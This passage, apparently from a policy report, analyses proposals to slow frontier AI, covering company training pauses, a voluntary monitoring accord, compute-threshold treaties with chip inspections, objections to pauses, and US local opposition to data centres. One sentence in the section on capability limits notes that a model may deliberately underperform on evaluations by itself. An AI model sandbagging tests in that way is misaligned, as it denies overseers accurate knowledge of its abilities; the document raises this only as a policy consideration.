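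These halts cost the companies something, but much less than the six months that the signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If a company works at double speed but loses six weeks of the year, it still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as it did the previous year:

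2 × (46 weeks ÷ 52 weeks) ≈ 1.8

Even this overstates the effect of the delay, because Anthropic went on improving its existing models. Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading in a new stock is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. In August the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that no formal agreement existed. AI also had no equivalent of the race officials who punish drivers for overtaking, and Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

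### The accord and the dialogue

The US government has so far chosen not to play that part. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised four layers of control:

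1. They monitor their models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They also did not agree to slow down. A company could follow all four rules and train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

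*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the accord a light regulatory approach and says Trump described it as "self-policing". In October he created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. He had also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, which will make it harder to discuss a ban on superintelligence with those agencies.

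In late September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks about AI. Amodei welcomed the channel as a step towards cooperation. Neither government accepted any limit, but a modest agreement does not rule out a larger one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty that ended their nuclear tests above ground.

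### How a binding limit would work

Nearly every draft treaty starts with training compute, because people can estimate it before training begins. The European Union already applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California applies its frontier AI law above 10²⁶. These laws require companies to assess and disclose risks but do not forbid them to train these models. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds.

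MIRI's draft would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ operations and would require inspectors to watch runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training Apertus, the public Swiss model, took about six times the permitted amount, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times. MIRI's researchers say their numbers are only guesses, which governments would have to study and revise.

A limit on training is useful only if someone can measure how much training is happening, so the treaty's members would have to count chips. This would be relatively easy because production is concentrated in a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips that AI developers use. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and track it to a registered data centre. Older chips would be harder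 to find, since smugglers have already moved many of them past American export controls.

MIRI's draft would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a model from 2022. Some arithmetic shows why such a small group might matter. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The time that a group of chips needs is therefore:

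training time = compute ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second)

A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about five years on 16 chips and about seven hours on 100,000. An unregistered group below the limit therefore could not do much harm in a reasonable time, but a large data centre could be used to break the treaty overnight.

Inspectors would therefore also have to check what registered chips were doing. A data centre that is answering users' questions looks much the same from outside as one that is training a forbidden model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine some chips at random and repeat small parts of the training, to see whether the snapshots matched the developer's account of it. If a cheater used a fraction *f* of the chips for forbidden training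 and inspectors examined *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips were being used to cheat and inspectors examined 100, they would have a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one. That is much higher than the one-in-three chance that was enough to deter cheating in the simplest version of the example with two rival states. But this calculation applies only to chips that inspectors know about. To find a secret data centre, they would have to rely on satellites, electricity records, spies and informers.

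Members would also need to agree on how to respond to a breach. They could begin with questions and a surprise inspection, then cut off the offender's supply of chips and impose sanctions. MIRI's draft goes further and would let members sabotage or bomb a data centre if necessary, even in a country that had not joined. This would make the treaty harder to ignore, but few governments would sign it lightly, since bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of disaster the treaty is meant to prevent.

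Finally, the treaty needs a condition for lifting the limit. A fixed date is clear but may arrive before anyone has solved the problem, while a requirement for scientific consensus may never be met. Miotti and Wasil propose that members meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* favours a conditional treaty, under which developers above a threshold would have to pass audits, and a network of government institutes could pause them if the risks were unacceptable. A developer that wanted the pause lifted would then have a reason to make its model safer.

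### Cheaper training and a fixed threshold

A compute threshold gets weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If *C* is the compute that a given ability requires now and *h* is the time in which better methods halve it, the requirement falls to a threshold *T* after:

time = *h* × log₂(*C* ÷ *T*)

Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as MIRI's proposed limit would allow. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, about nine halvings would close the gap, so in roughly six years someone could train a model as good as Grok 4 without exceeding the limit. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so this could take anywhere from under four years to more than ten.

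A treaty would probably lengthen the halving time, since researchers often discover or confirm better methods through large experiments. MIRI's researchers would not rely on this slowdown. Their draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient, and they would let the treaty's members lower the threshold.

People also disagree about which compute a treaty should count. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* explains, some would count only initial training, while others would add later training and the compute a model uses to answer questions. This matters more now because developers get much of a model's ability from later training and from letting it work longer on each problem. If a treaty counted only initial training, companies could shift compute to the other stages.

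Amodei would avoid these problems by limiting abilities instead of compute. According to Diario TI, he wants an agency to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he has not said what the thresholds should be. His approach targets the danger more directly. However, an inspector can't measure a model's abilities before it is trained, and a company may train its model to do badly on the tests, or the model may do so by itself. Compute is a crude measure, but it is much harder to fake. A sensible law would probably use compute to decide which models to inspect and tests to decide which ones to stop.

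### Whether rivals would stop

The most common objection is that a country or company that stops will only hand the lead to another. Axios called the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By these figures, a six-week delay would use up a large part of a company's lead over its American rivals, but at most a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China.

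The best reply is that hardly anyone proposes that one side halt indefinitely. The employees and MIRI's researchers want rivals to stop together, with inspections to verify it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) complained that Amodei was objecting to a pause without China, and asked him to say whether he would support one that included everybody.

The objection also assumes that the winner of the race gains something. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would be as deadly to the country that built it as to everyone else, a government that believed this would have no reason to build it first, whatever its rivals did. But governments may disagree about the danger, and one that considers the risk small will still want to win and will suspect that a rival's warnings are a trick. So a shared understanding of the risk may matter as much to a treaty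 as good inspections, and the talks between the United States and China could be useful even if they lead to no treaty for years.

### The jump after a pause

A pause could also store up trouble for later. Chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving their methods, so developers could train a much more powerful model as soon as the pause ended. People in the field call this an overhang. Epoch AI has estimated that developers increased the compute for leading models by four to five times a year. If the available compute kept growing fourfold a year during a two-year pause, and better methods kept halving the requirement every eight months, the next model could have the benefit of 128 times as much effective compute:

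4² × 2³ = 16 × 8 = 128

Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level through a series of models, and people could have learned from the failures of each. This is a serious objection to a long pause that ends all at once, but for a six-month pause the same calculation gives a jump of only about 3.4 times.

The overhang could be smaller than this, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. A government could also lift the limit gradually. If it doubled the permitted compute every three months, developers would take 21 months to make up the factor of 128, leaving time to study several models along the way. The objection is therefore strongest against a sudden end to a pause. It still makes pacing look more attractive than stopping, because people would continue to learn from new models.

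### The cost of waiting

A delay would postpone the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. With a pause of even a year or two, someone with such a disease could die before a cure is found.

A rough calculation puts both sides of this on the same scale. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of some 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. It would save more than it cost if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than:

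60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough. The calculation leaves out economic growth and future generations, and it counts the death of a very old person the same as that of a child. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the danger. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce it greatly if researchers use the time well. A pause could also increase the danger by letting less careful developers catch up.

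Supporters of a limit add that people, including doctors and biologists, could keep using existing AI models. Under most proposals, companies could also still develop narrow systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. This would preserve some of the medical benefit, though it is hard to say how much.

### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Enforcing a limit might require so much surveillance that it would create an oppressive political order. Bostrom explored this problem in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He imagined inventions as balls that people draw from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

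Bostrom asked readers to suppose that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make an atomic bomb, by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then have destroyed a city with a bomb made in a kitchen. Bostrom argued that no society could survive this for long in what he called the semi-anarchic default condition, in which police can't reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would use the weapon. He hypothesized that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless people leave this condition.

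Leaving it might mean far more intrusive policing. Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software searches the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He did not recommend building this now, and he discussed how it could lead to tyranny, but he thought it might be the only way to survive in a sufficiently vulnerable world.

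This goes well beyond what Ayres feared from plutonium, because Ayres thought citizens could refuse the technology and keep their liberty. In Bostrom's kitchen example, a society can refuse the technology only by watching everyone. A limit on technology can therefore be inherently political in Winner's sense, just as a technology can, and its supporters have to consider the political order it requires as well as the one it prevents.

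How intrusive a limit on AI training would be depends on how much hardware is dangerous, as it does for stolen weights. As long as frontier training needs large data centres, a limit on it would be far less intrusive than most police work, but this would change if training came to need less hardware. If methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, inspectors would have to halve the number of chips allowed in an unregistered group every eight months to prevent the same ability from being trained. The limit would fall from 16 chips to one in 32 months.

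MIRI proposes restricting research that makes training cheaper. This would avoid inspecting home computers, but it would mean barring some scientists from studying or publishing certain things. The biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria accepted something similar, but voluntarily, and companies were not paying huge salaries for the results. The best reply to the objection about surveillance is therefore that a limit lasting a few years would need little of it, and that people could use those years to develop safer AI or better defences. This reply does little to support a permanent limit.

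### Who gains from a limit

Many critics suspect that companies that ask for rules want to keep out competitors. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the proposed slowdown is a safety measure or a "strategic retreat". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that only firms that can afford large legal teams could comply, so the leading laboratories would end up writing the rules. As quoted by Freedom Bunker, he also objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

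The suspicion is reasonable. Economists normally call an agreement between competitors to produce less a cartel, which is one reason Amodei says companies would need government support to coordinate. Open-weight models are a further source of conflict. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed a letter defending them, though the company said it had never advocated banning them. A treaty would probably have to stop companies from publishing the weights of very capable models, because nobody could pause or withdraw the copies afterwards, and this restriction would suit companies that sell access to such models.

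Whether a limit favours large companies depends on its form. A licence that costs millions of dollars in legal fees would burden a small firm more than a large one. A cap on compute would restrict only the biggest companies, since only they can afford to reach it, and would give smaller ones time to catch up. Amodei's proposals include terms that a company trying only to protect itself would not usually request. They would apply only to frontier companies, leave states free to pass stricter laws, and keep AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had followed the rules.

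Le Pogam's worry about the officials is harder to answer. An agency that could block any frontier model would have great power over the industry, and a president could use that power to reward friends or demand models that suited his politics. Splitting the decision among several bodies, publishing their reasons and allowing appeals to a court would reduce the danger but also slow the agency down.

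Outside evaluators are supposed to prevent the companies from abusing the arrangement. To do so they need to see everything important, and thezvi doubts that they do. He writes that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks a company could easily game a legal requirement to report on its own risks. If he is right, mandatory rules would need penalties and independent inspectors with legal powers, as in aviation.

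### Speeding up protection

A society could try to change the order in which technologies arrive instead of slowing AI as a whole. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection is ready first. The proposal fits his completion conjecture, because even if people will eventually obtain every important ability, they can still benefit from the order, for example by getting a vaccine before the virus.

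In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less likely to cause harm, as when developers train a language model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology itself, as ventilation and ultraviolet lamps would in an epidemic. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for a similar programme, which he called "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

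This approach has political advantages. It gives people something to build, it needs no treaty, and one country can pursue it without falling behind. A small example is Anthropic's 14-day rule, which lets staff use a new model for safety research immediately but makes them wait before using it to improve the next one. Diario TI reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100.

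The same research is often both protective and dangerous. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them, but also helps thieves exploit them. OpenAI's researchers developed a method of training models on human preferences partly to make them safer, and they used the same method to turn an awkward text predictor into ChatGPT. Defence can also be slower than attack. A company can release a new model in a day, while hospitals may take years to replace their old computers. Speeding up protection is still worthwhile, but it may work only if the development of dangerous capabilities also slows.

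### Slowing AI as ordinary politics

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in her December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing its development. Many of her colleagues feared that AI could kill everyone, but they spent their time looking for a technical solution and treated slowing down as extreme or hopeless. Grace suspected that they pictured a world government banning computers, or something close to terrorism.

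Grace pointed out that slowing a technology is usually more mundane than that. Regulators ask for more evidence, funders support something else, professional bodies write codes of conduct, and some people choose another job. Her examples of slowed technologies included medical research, nuclear power, geoengineering and gene splicing, many of which also appear in Maas's survey. She wrote that American regulators held up trials of a vaccine against group A streptococcus for decades, though the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. That example supports her claim that restraint is possible, but it also suggests that restraint can do harm.

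Grace also questioned the idea that AI is an arms race. In an ordinary race, each side would rather win than lose. If the first to finish may kill everyone, including themselves, the choice looks more like deciding whether to join a group suicide, and a player who understands this will want to persuade the others instead of beating them. She added that a campaign to slow AI would not have to win over the whole world, because a fairly small number of researchers, executives and officials made most of the important decisions, and they also wanted to stay alive.

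Later events have supported much of her argument. When she wrote, hardly any senior people at frontier laboratories publicly favoured slowing down. Within four years, well over a thousand employees and several chief executives had said that it might be necessary. Companies also stopped some of their own training without a world government. Her comparison with ordinary regulation also counters the view that any limit on AI is an attack on progress, since drug companies accept years of required trials and no one concludes that society opposes medicine.

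But ordinary politics usually works slowly, and its successes often come after a disaster. In 1938, the United States passed a law requiring drug makers to show that their products were safe, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. That law still came in time to protect later patients. Grace's colleagues worried that the first serious accident with advanced AI might kill everyone, leaving no chance to legislate afterward.

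## Local refusals of AI data centres

In the United States, the firmest limits that ordinary politics has placed on AI so far are on data centres, the large buildings full of computers where models are trained and run. Nobody outside a company votes on whether it should train a new model, but a town or county can approve or reject a data centre, which takes up land, uses a great deal of electricity and often needs water for cooling. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

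### The permissions a data centre needs

A developer usually needs several permissions, and lacking any one of them can stop a project. Towns and counties control zoning, the rules about what people may build where, so they can refuse to let a developer turn farmland into an industrial site. State agencies issue permits for air pollution and for rainwater runoff from construction sites. A utility or grid operator must connect the building to the power network. In Texas, a 2025 law called Senate Bill 6 lets the state demand information from any user that draws 75 megawatts or more, enough for over 50,000 homes, and potentially reduce its supply in an emergency (Troutman, 2026).

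A state can also let companies build data centres but stop offering them tax breaks. Texas's tax breaks for data centres have grown to more than $1 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* reports that Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have frozen theirs. It also reports that 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres.

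Communities that want time to write rules have more often chosen a moratorium. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) describes one in the small town of Perth, New York, whose supervisor cited energy use and a wish to keep control of the decision. In July 2026 New York imposed a one-year moratorium on large data centres, the first state to impose one.

### The Texas pause

Texas had courted the industry for about a decade, and in November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott was still calling the state the epicentre of AI development. On 3 August 2026 he ordered regulators to audit data centres waiting to join the grid before approving any more connections. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and plans for dealing with noise, light and traffic (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT, which runs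 most of the Texas grid, had received requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand.

*Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the audit covered only about 250 to 300 projects, although many news reports said Abbott had frozen more than 1,800. The larger figure was the number of requests in the queue, and the chairman of the utility commission had already said that much of this load would never come to Texas. ERCOT had planned to do much of the checking anyway. The order also had large exceptions for areas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, and for projects that generated their own power. The state's agriculture commissioner called it "all hat and no cattle", according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

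On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too. Campaigners soon noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The environmental pause ended on 16 November. One early permit went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause apparently continued. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that it had ended. ERCOT was due to file its findings by 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later.

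By then Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had dismissed the audit as a political ploy and promised a moratorium until the legislature passed protections for Texans. She can probably extend the pause on her own authority after she takes office in January. But Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) points out that she cannot end tax breaks or give communities more say without the legislature, and Republicans still control the state senate.

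The pause has already produced information, evidently because companies answer questions more readily when they can't build until they do. When the utility commission earlier asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, only 28 replied. Once grid connections depended on answering, ERCOT received answers from 93 percent of 465 projects.

### Reversals in Hill County and Maine

Hill County, a rural area outside Dallas, had acted three months before the governor. In May 2026 its commissioners heard hours of hostile testimony and approved a one-year moratorium on new data centres and energy storage. One commissioner said developers had found "a sweet spot" in a state with few rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). A developer sued, and by mid-August the county had rescinded the moratorium.

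According to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026), developers in such cases mostly argue that local officials have no power to decide. So a county can lose without anyone showing that it was wrong about its water supply. Similarly, no court ever ruled on the harm that farm workers alleged when they sued over the tomato harvester.

Maine's legislature passed a bill that would have temporarily frozen approvals for data centres above 20 megawatts and set up a council to study them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026. She broadly supported the idea, but the bill did not exempt a $550 million project in Jay, a town whose mill had closed in 2023. The legislature failed to override the veto (McGuireWoods, 2026). A statewide moratorium protects towns that want to refuse data centres, but it also prevents a town from accepting one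 when it might have good reasons to.

### What residents object to

Americans have quickly turned against data centres. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, seven in ten opposed having one in their area. In August, a poll by Embold Research and Heatmap Pro, the news site Heatmap's data service, found 75 percent opposed. A year earlier, people had been roughly evenly split.

Many of the data centre measures that US voters approved in November 2026 restricted the facilities without banning them. These measures capped a facility's power demand, usually at 25 megawatts, paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, or required public consent for large projects. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that voters banned data centres or halted all planned ones in every measure but one. Some places did pass outright bans, including Urbana and Hubbard,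 Ohio, where about three-quarters of voters supported them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

People give several different reasons for opposing data centres, and a developer could answer most of them without giving up the project.

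| Objection | What residents fear | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Power bills | Households pay for new lines and power stations | Charging developers the full cost |
| Water | Cooling uses up scarce local supplies | Air cooling, or reusing the same water |
| Noise and pollution | Fans and gas turbines run day and night | Greater distance, quieter equipment, cleaner power |
| Land | Farms and open country disappear | A former industrial site |
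| Jobs and taxes | Few permanent jobs, despite large tax breaks | Ending the tax breaks |
| Lack of control | Officials make secret deals with developers | Public contracts and local votes |
| Distrust of AI | The computers will do harm wherever they are | Nothing the developer can do to the building |

Some of these fears are better supported than others. Companies say that people exaggerate the water problem, and Sam Altman claims that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Even if he is right, an average per query doesn't show how much water one data centre takes from a town's supply. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) mentions a project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months before low water pressure alerted the neighbours.

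It is hard to tell how many people object to AI itself. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. Hinojosa said in an interview that she did not hate data centres, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas" (TechRadar, *‘I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas’*).

A candidate in Texas complained that "the people have no say" (quoted in Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Winner feared that critics of a technology would have to disguise such complaints as worries about health or cost. The candidate made hers openly and won, although concerns about power bills and water probably helped her at least as much.

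### Counting the blocked projects

The most widely cited counts come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs that tracks local opposition, and from Heatmap Pro. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts blocked and delayed projects together. Heatmap Pro counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

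| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Cancelled | At least $260 billion |

About half of Heatmap Pro's total came in the last three months. Its researchers think the total is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost and some projects stalled by the moratoria in Texas and New York are left out. But developers also propose more data centres than they expect to build, so some of the cancelled projects might never have opened anyway.

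A more dramatic comparison is less reliable. Live in the Future cites an estimate by Bernstein Research that opposition has stranded 38 gigawatts of planned capacity, and says this is 2.5 times the 15 gigawatts of all the data centres now operating in the country. The second number can't be right if it includes every data centre. Americans' data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Pew Research figures in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Their average demand was therefore:

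183,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,784 hours ≈ 21 gigawatts

The 38-gigawatt figure may still be roughly correct, but it is less than twice average demand in 2024, and demand has grown since.

### Whether the projects go elsewhere

The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The $260 billion in cancelled projects is about a third as much, but the comparison is rough because a large project's price covers several years and the companies also build abroad. Local opposition is a serious obstacle to the industry, but construction continues on a huge scale.

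A count of cancellations also doesn't show whether developers redesign their projects or build elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a data centre called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water. The developer continued the project on the same site, outside the city limits, but switched to air cooling, which saved water. After protests over gas turbines at its first data centre in Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI put the turbines for its second one across the state line in Mississippi, where residents now complain about the pollution. The exception for self-powered projects in Texas could have a similar effect, since it rewards developers who build gas generators near rural communities.

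Refusing sites seems to limit total data centre construction to some extent. The National Law Review reports early signs that data centres with power and permits are becoming more valuable because new ones are harder to open. If developers could easily build elsewhere, existing sites would gain little value. The higher rents go to companies that already own data centres, so refusals benefit part of the industry that some campaigners want to weaken.

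A developer needs very few towns to say yes. Suppose each town refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others, and the developer asks *n* towns:

chance that at least one accepts = 1 − *r*ⁿ

If three in four towns refuse and each decides independently, a developer that asks ten towns has about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that accepts. In practice, towns copy one another, which makes the developer's task harder, and each attempt takes months. A state moratorium matters more than a town's because it removes hundreds of possible sites at once.

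The 25-megawatt caps would seriously restrict frontier AI if every place had one, though critics have questioned whether they have any technical basis. Including cooling, an Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 25 megawatts could run about 18,000 of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would take a little over two years to train a model like Grok 4. The cap would work like a crude compute threshold, though developers could partly avoid it by using more efficient chips or linking several sites. As long as only some towns have caps, a company can train an enormous model in a town that doesn't.

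### Neighbours and the common good

Supporters of the industry often call this opposition NIMBYism, from "not in my back yard". Nearly everyone uses services that run in data centres, and people who want those services but insist the buildings go elsewhere are asking strangers to put up with the noise. President Trump said that communities opposed to data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". Most of the polls measure people's views on data centres in their own area, so they can't be used to refute the charge of NIMBYism. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June, only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data centre construction in general, so the unease isn't only about living near one.

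Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, describes the fight over data centres as part of an older struggle over who benefits from industry and who lives with its pollution. It traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged xAI. Neighbours who object to a project that harms them while its profits go elsewhere have a complaint about justice as well as a personal interest.

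Winner's argument also allows citizens to consider their own interests. He wanted people to examine a technical system before they have to live under it, and voters in any election consider their own bills. More than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives. Still, a vote on 25 megawatts falls short of what he wanted. It decides whether a building may go up but not who will control the AI, and voters usually hear nothing like the months of testimony on gene splicing that the citizens' board in Cambridge heard.

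Local refusals can also push data centres towards places less able to refuse them. A town whose residents have lawyers and spare time can fight a developer more easily than a poor town that needs the tax revenue. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the industry, recommends state or regional moratoria partly because the effects of a data centre reach beyond the county that approves it.

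Some of the industry's defenders blame foreign interference. The Institute for Energy Research's *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers* says that Chinese operators used ChatGPT to make comic strips about rising electricity bills, and that the social network X found a bot farm with 200 China-linked accounts. This may well have happened, but it can't plausibly explain 40 local votes, some won by three to one.

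### Who can overrule a town

Courts and state law restrict what a town can refuse. A developer who has final approval often has a vested right to build, so many of the November measures will mainly affect later projects. Some governors have strengthened local control. In August 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania ordered state agencies to wait for a local government's approval before issuing their own permits for a data centre.

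The federal government has mostly left these refusals alone, despite Trump's remarks. In December 2025 he asked his advisers to draft a law overriding many state rules on AI, but told them to spare state rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting. One Senate bill would stop utilities from charging ordinary customers for the power and grid upgrades that large new data centres need. This would address a common objection without changing who decides whether a data centre is built. Members of both chambers have introduced moratorium bills.

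The administration has also chosen sites on federal land, where towns generally cannot use zoning to block data centres. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its own properties for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina.
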